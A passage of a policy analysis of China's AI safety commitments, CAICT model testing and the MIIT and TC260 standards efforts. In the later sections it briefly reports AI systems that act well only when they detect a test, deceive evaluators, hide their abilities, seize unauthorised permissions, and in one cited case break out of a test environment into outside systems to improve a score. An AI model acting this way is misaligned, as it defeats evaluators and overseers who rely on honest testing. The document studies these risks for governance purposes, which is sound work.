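Another problem is that CAICT has anonymised most of the results it has reported, according to ChinAI. In 2025 it tested coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.AI). All three companies had endorsed the 2024 Commitments, but readers cannot tell which of them made the two models that CAICT rated high risk. CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attack. CAICT can use such findings to put private pressure on a developer, but customers cannot act on them.

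By early December 2026, CAICT had gathered disclosures from most signatories and tested some of their models. No public audit is known to have compared a named company's disclosures with its conduct. Signatories have occasionally shown signs of caution, such as Zhipu's staged release of its GLM-5.3 model, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* listed among its September headlines. But a company might stage a release for many reasons, and nothing connects this one to the commitments.

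### How standards could make the promises checkable

A technical standard could replace "rigorously test" with requirements that an outside assessor can check. For the chemical example, it might specify the questions, the methods of attack, the number of attempts and the maximum failure rate. The two competitors would then have to pass the same test.

MIIT began building a system of this kind in December 2024, the month of AIIA's launch, when it set up a committee on AI standards with a working group on safety and governance. On 27 March 2025 the committee released a draft plan for standards on governance, infrastructure, cybersecurity, data, models, applications and the use of AI for security. The draft allowed two to three years to complete the standards, which would mean finishing between early 2027 and early 2028. Concordia AI found that several of the planned standards touched on frontier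 safety, including ones on risk classification and agents. The committee published the 2025 edition of its guide in July 2025.

CAICT is leading one of the projects, an industry standard on how organisations manage the risks of AI systems. It would set requirements for a company's organisation, procedures and risk controls, and an assessor could check the company against them under commitment 1.

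CAICT's January 2026 report shows what such standards might contain. It sets out management and technical measures for developing, deploying and using a model. Before deployment, for example, a company should test the model's settings, external data and safety filters. After a major change, it should assess the risks again. For models that might behave well only when they detect a test, the report points to "honeypot" evaluations, which disguise the test as an ordinary task.

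The report also says that AI safety staff in large companies usually sit in one business department and struggle to coordinate the technical, legal and research teams they need help from. A company can therefore have the safety team that commitment 1 requires without giving it much influence over a launch. The report adds that the industry lacks an agreed safety benchmark, which makes it hard to compare results from different testers. Until there is one, a common threshold would be of little use.

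Even a finished standard would not automatically bind anyone. Industry standards in China are legally recommendations, and they gain force when a regulator refers to them or a large customer demands a certificate. Foreign customers could eventually demand certificates too. The chair's statement from the July 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (Xinhua, *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明（全文）*, 2026) calls for faster work on safety standards and for countries to recognise one another's. With mutual recognition, a Chinese exporter could use a single certificate in several markets.

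### The separate work of TC260

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, leads China's other main effort to write AI safety standards, which is largely outside Yu's line of authority. The committee sits under the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It writes national standards, while MIIT's committee works on lower-ranking industry standards. In January 2025 TC260 published a draft map of 24 existing and future standards, with plans to cover loss of control, alignment and agents. That September it issued guidelines for classifying and responding to AI security incidents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Those guidelines could help if someone misused a model after release, but they would not determine whether it should be released.

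TC260 also publishes a general framework on AI risk, and released the third version on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two drafting bodies, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration. CAICT may have been among the unnamed research institutes and companies that Xinhua also mentions.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is far more specific about dangerous behaviour than the commitments are. It describes models that acquire system permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators or hide their abilities, and it cites a case in which a model broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve its score. It has separate sections on agents and embodied AI, which AIIA's sixth commitment no longer mentions, and a long appendix on managing the risks of agents. TC260's statement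 of principles still makes innovation the first priority, but it also calls for research on agreed rules for catastrophic risks.

TC260's most useful idea for the chemical example is a common scale of risk. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes five levels, from "low" to "extremely serious", which depend on where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. TC260 has also been drafting a national standard for grading AI applications. With a shared scale, two companies selling the same product should give it the same grade, whereas under the commitments each company sets its own baseline.

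But the scale is a poor fit for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot know in advance where or how widely people will use it. A grade based on use also might not reflect that the model can explain how to make a toxic chemical. TC260's framework is not binding either, although the Carnegie Endowment thought it could preview future standards and possibly regulations. For now, neither the framework nor the commitments would prevent the competitor with the 5% baseline from releasing its model.
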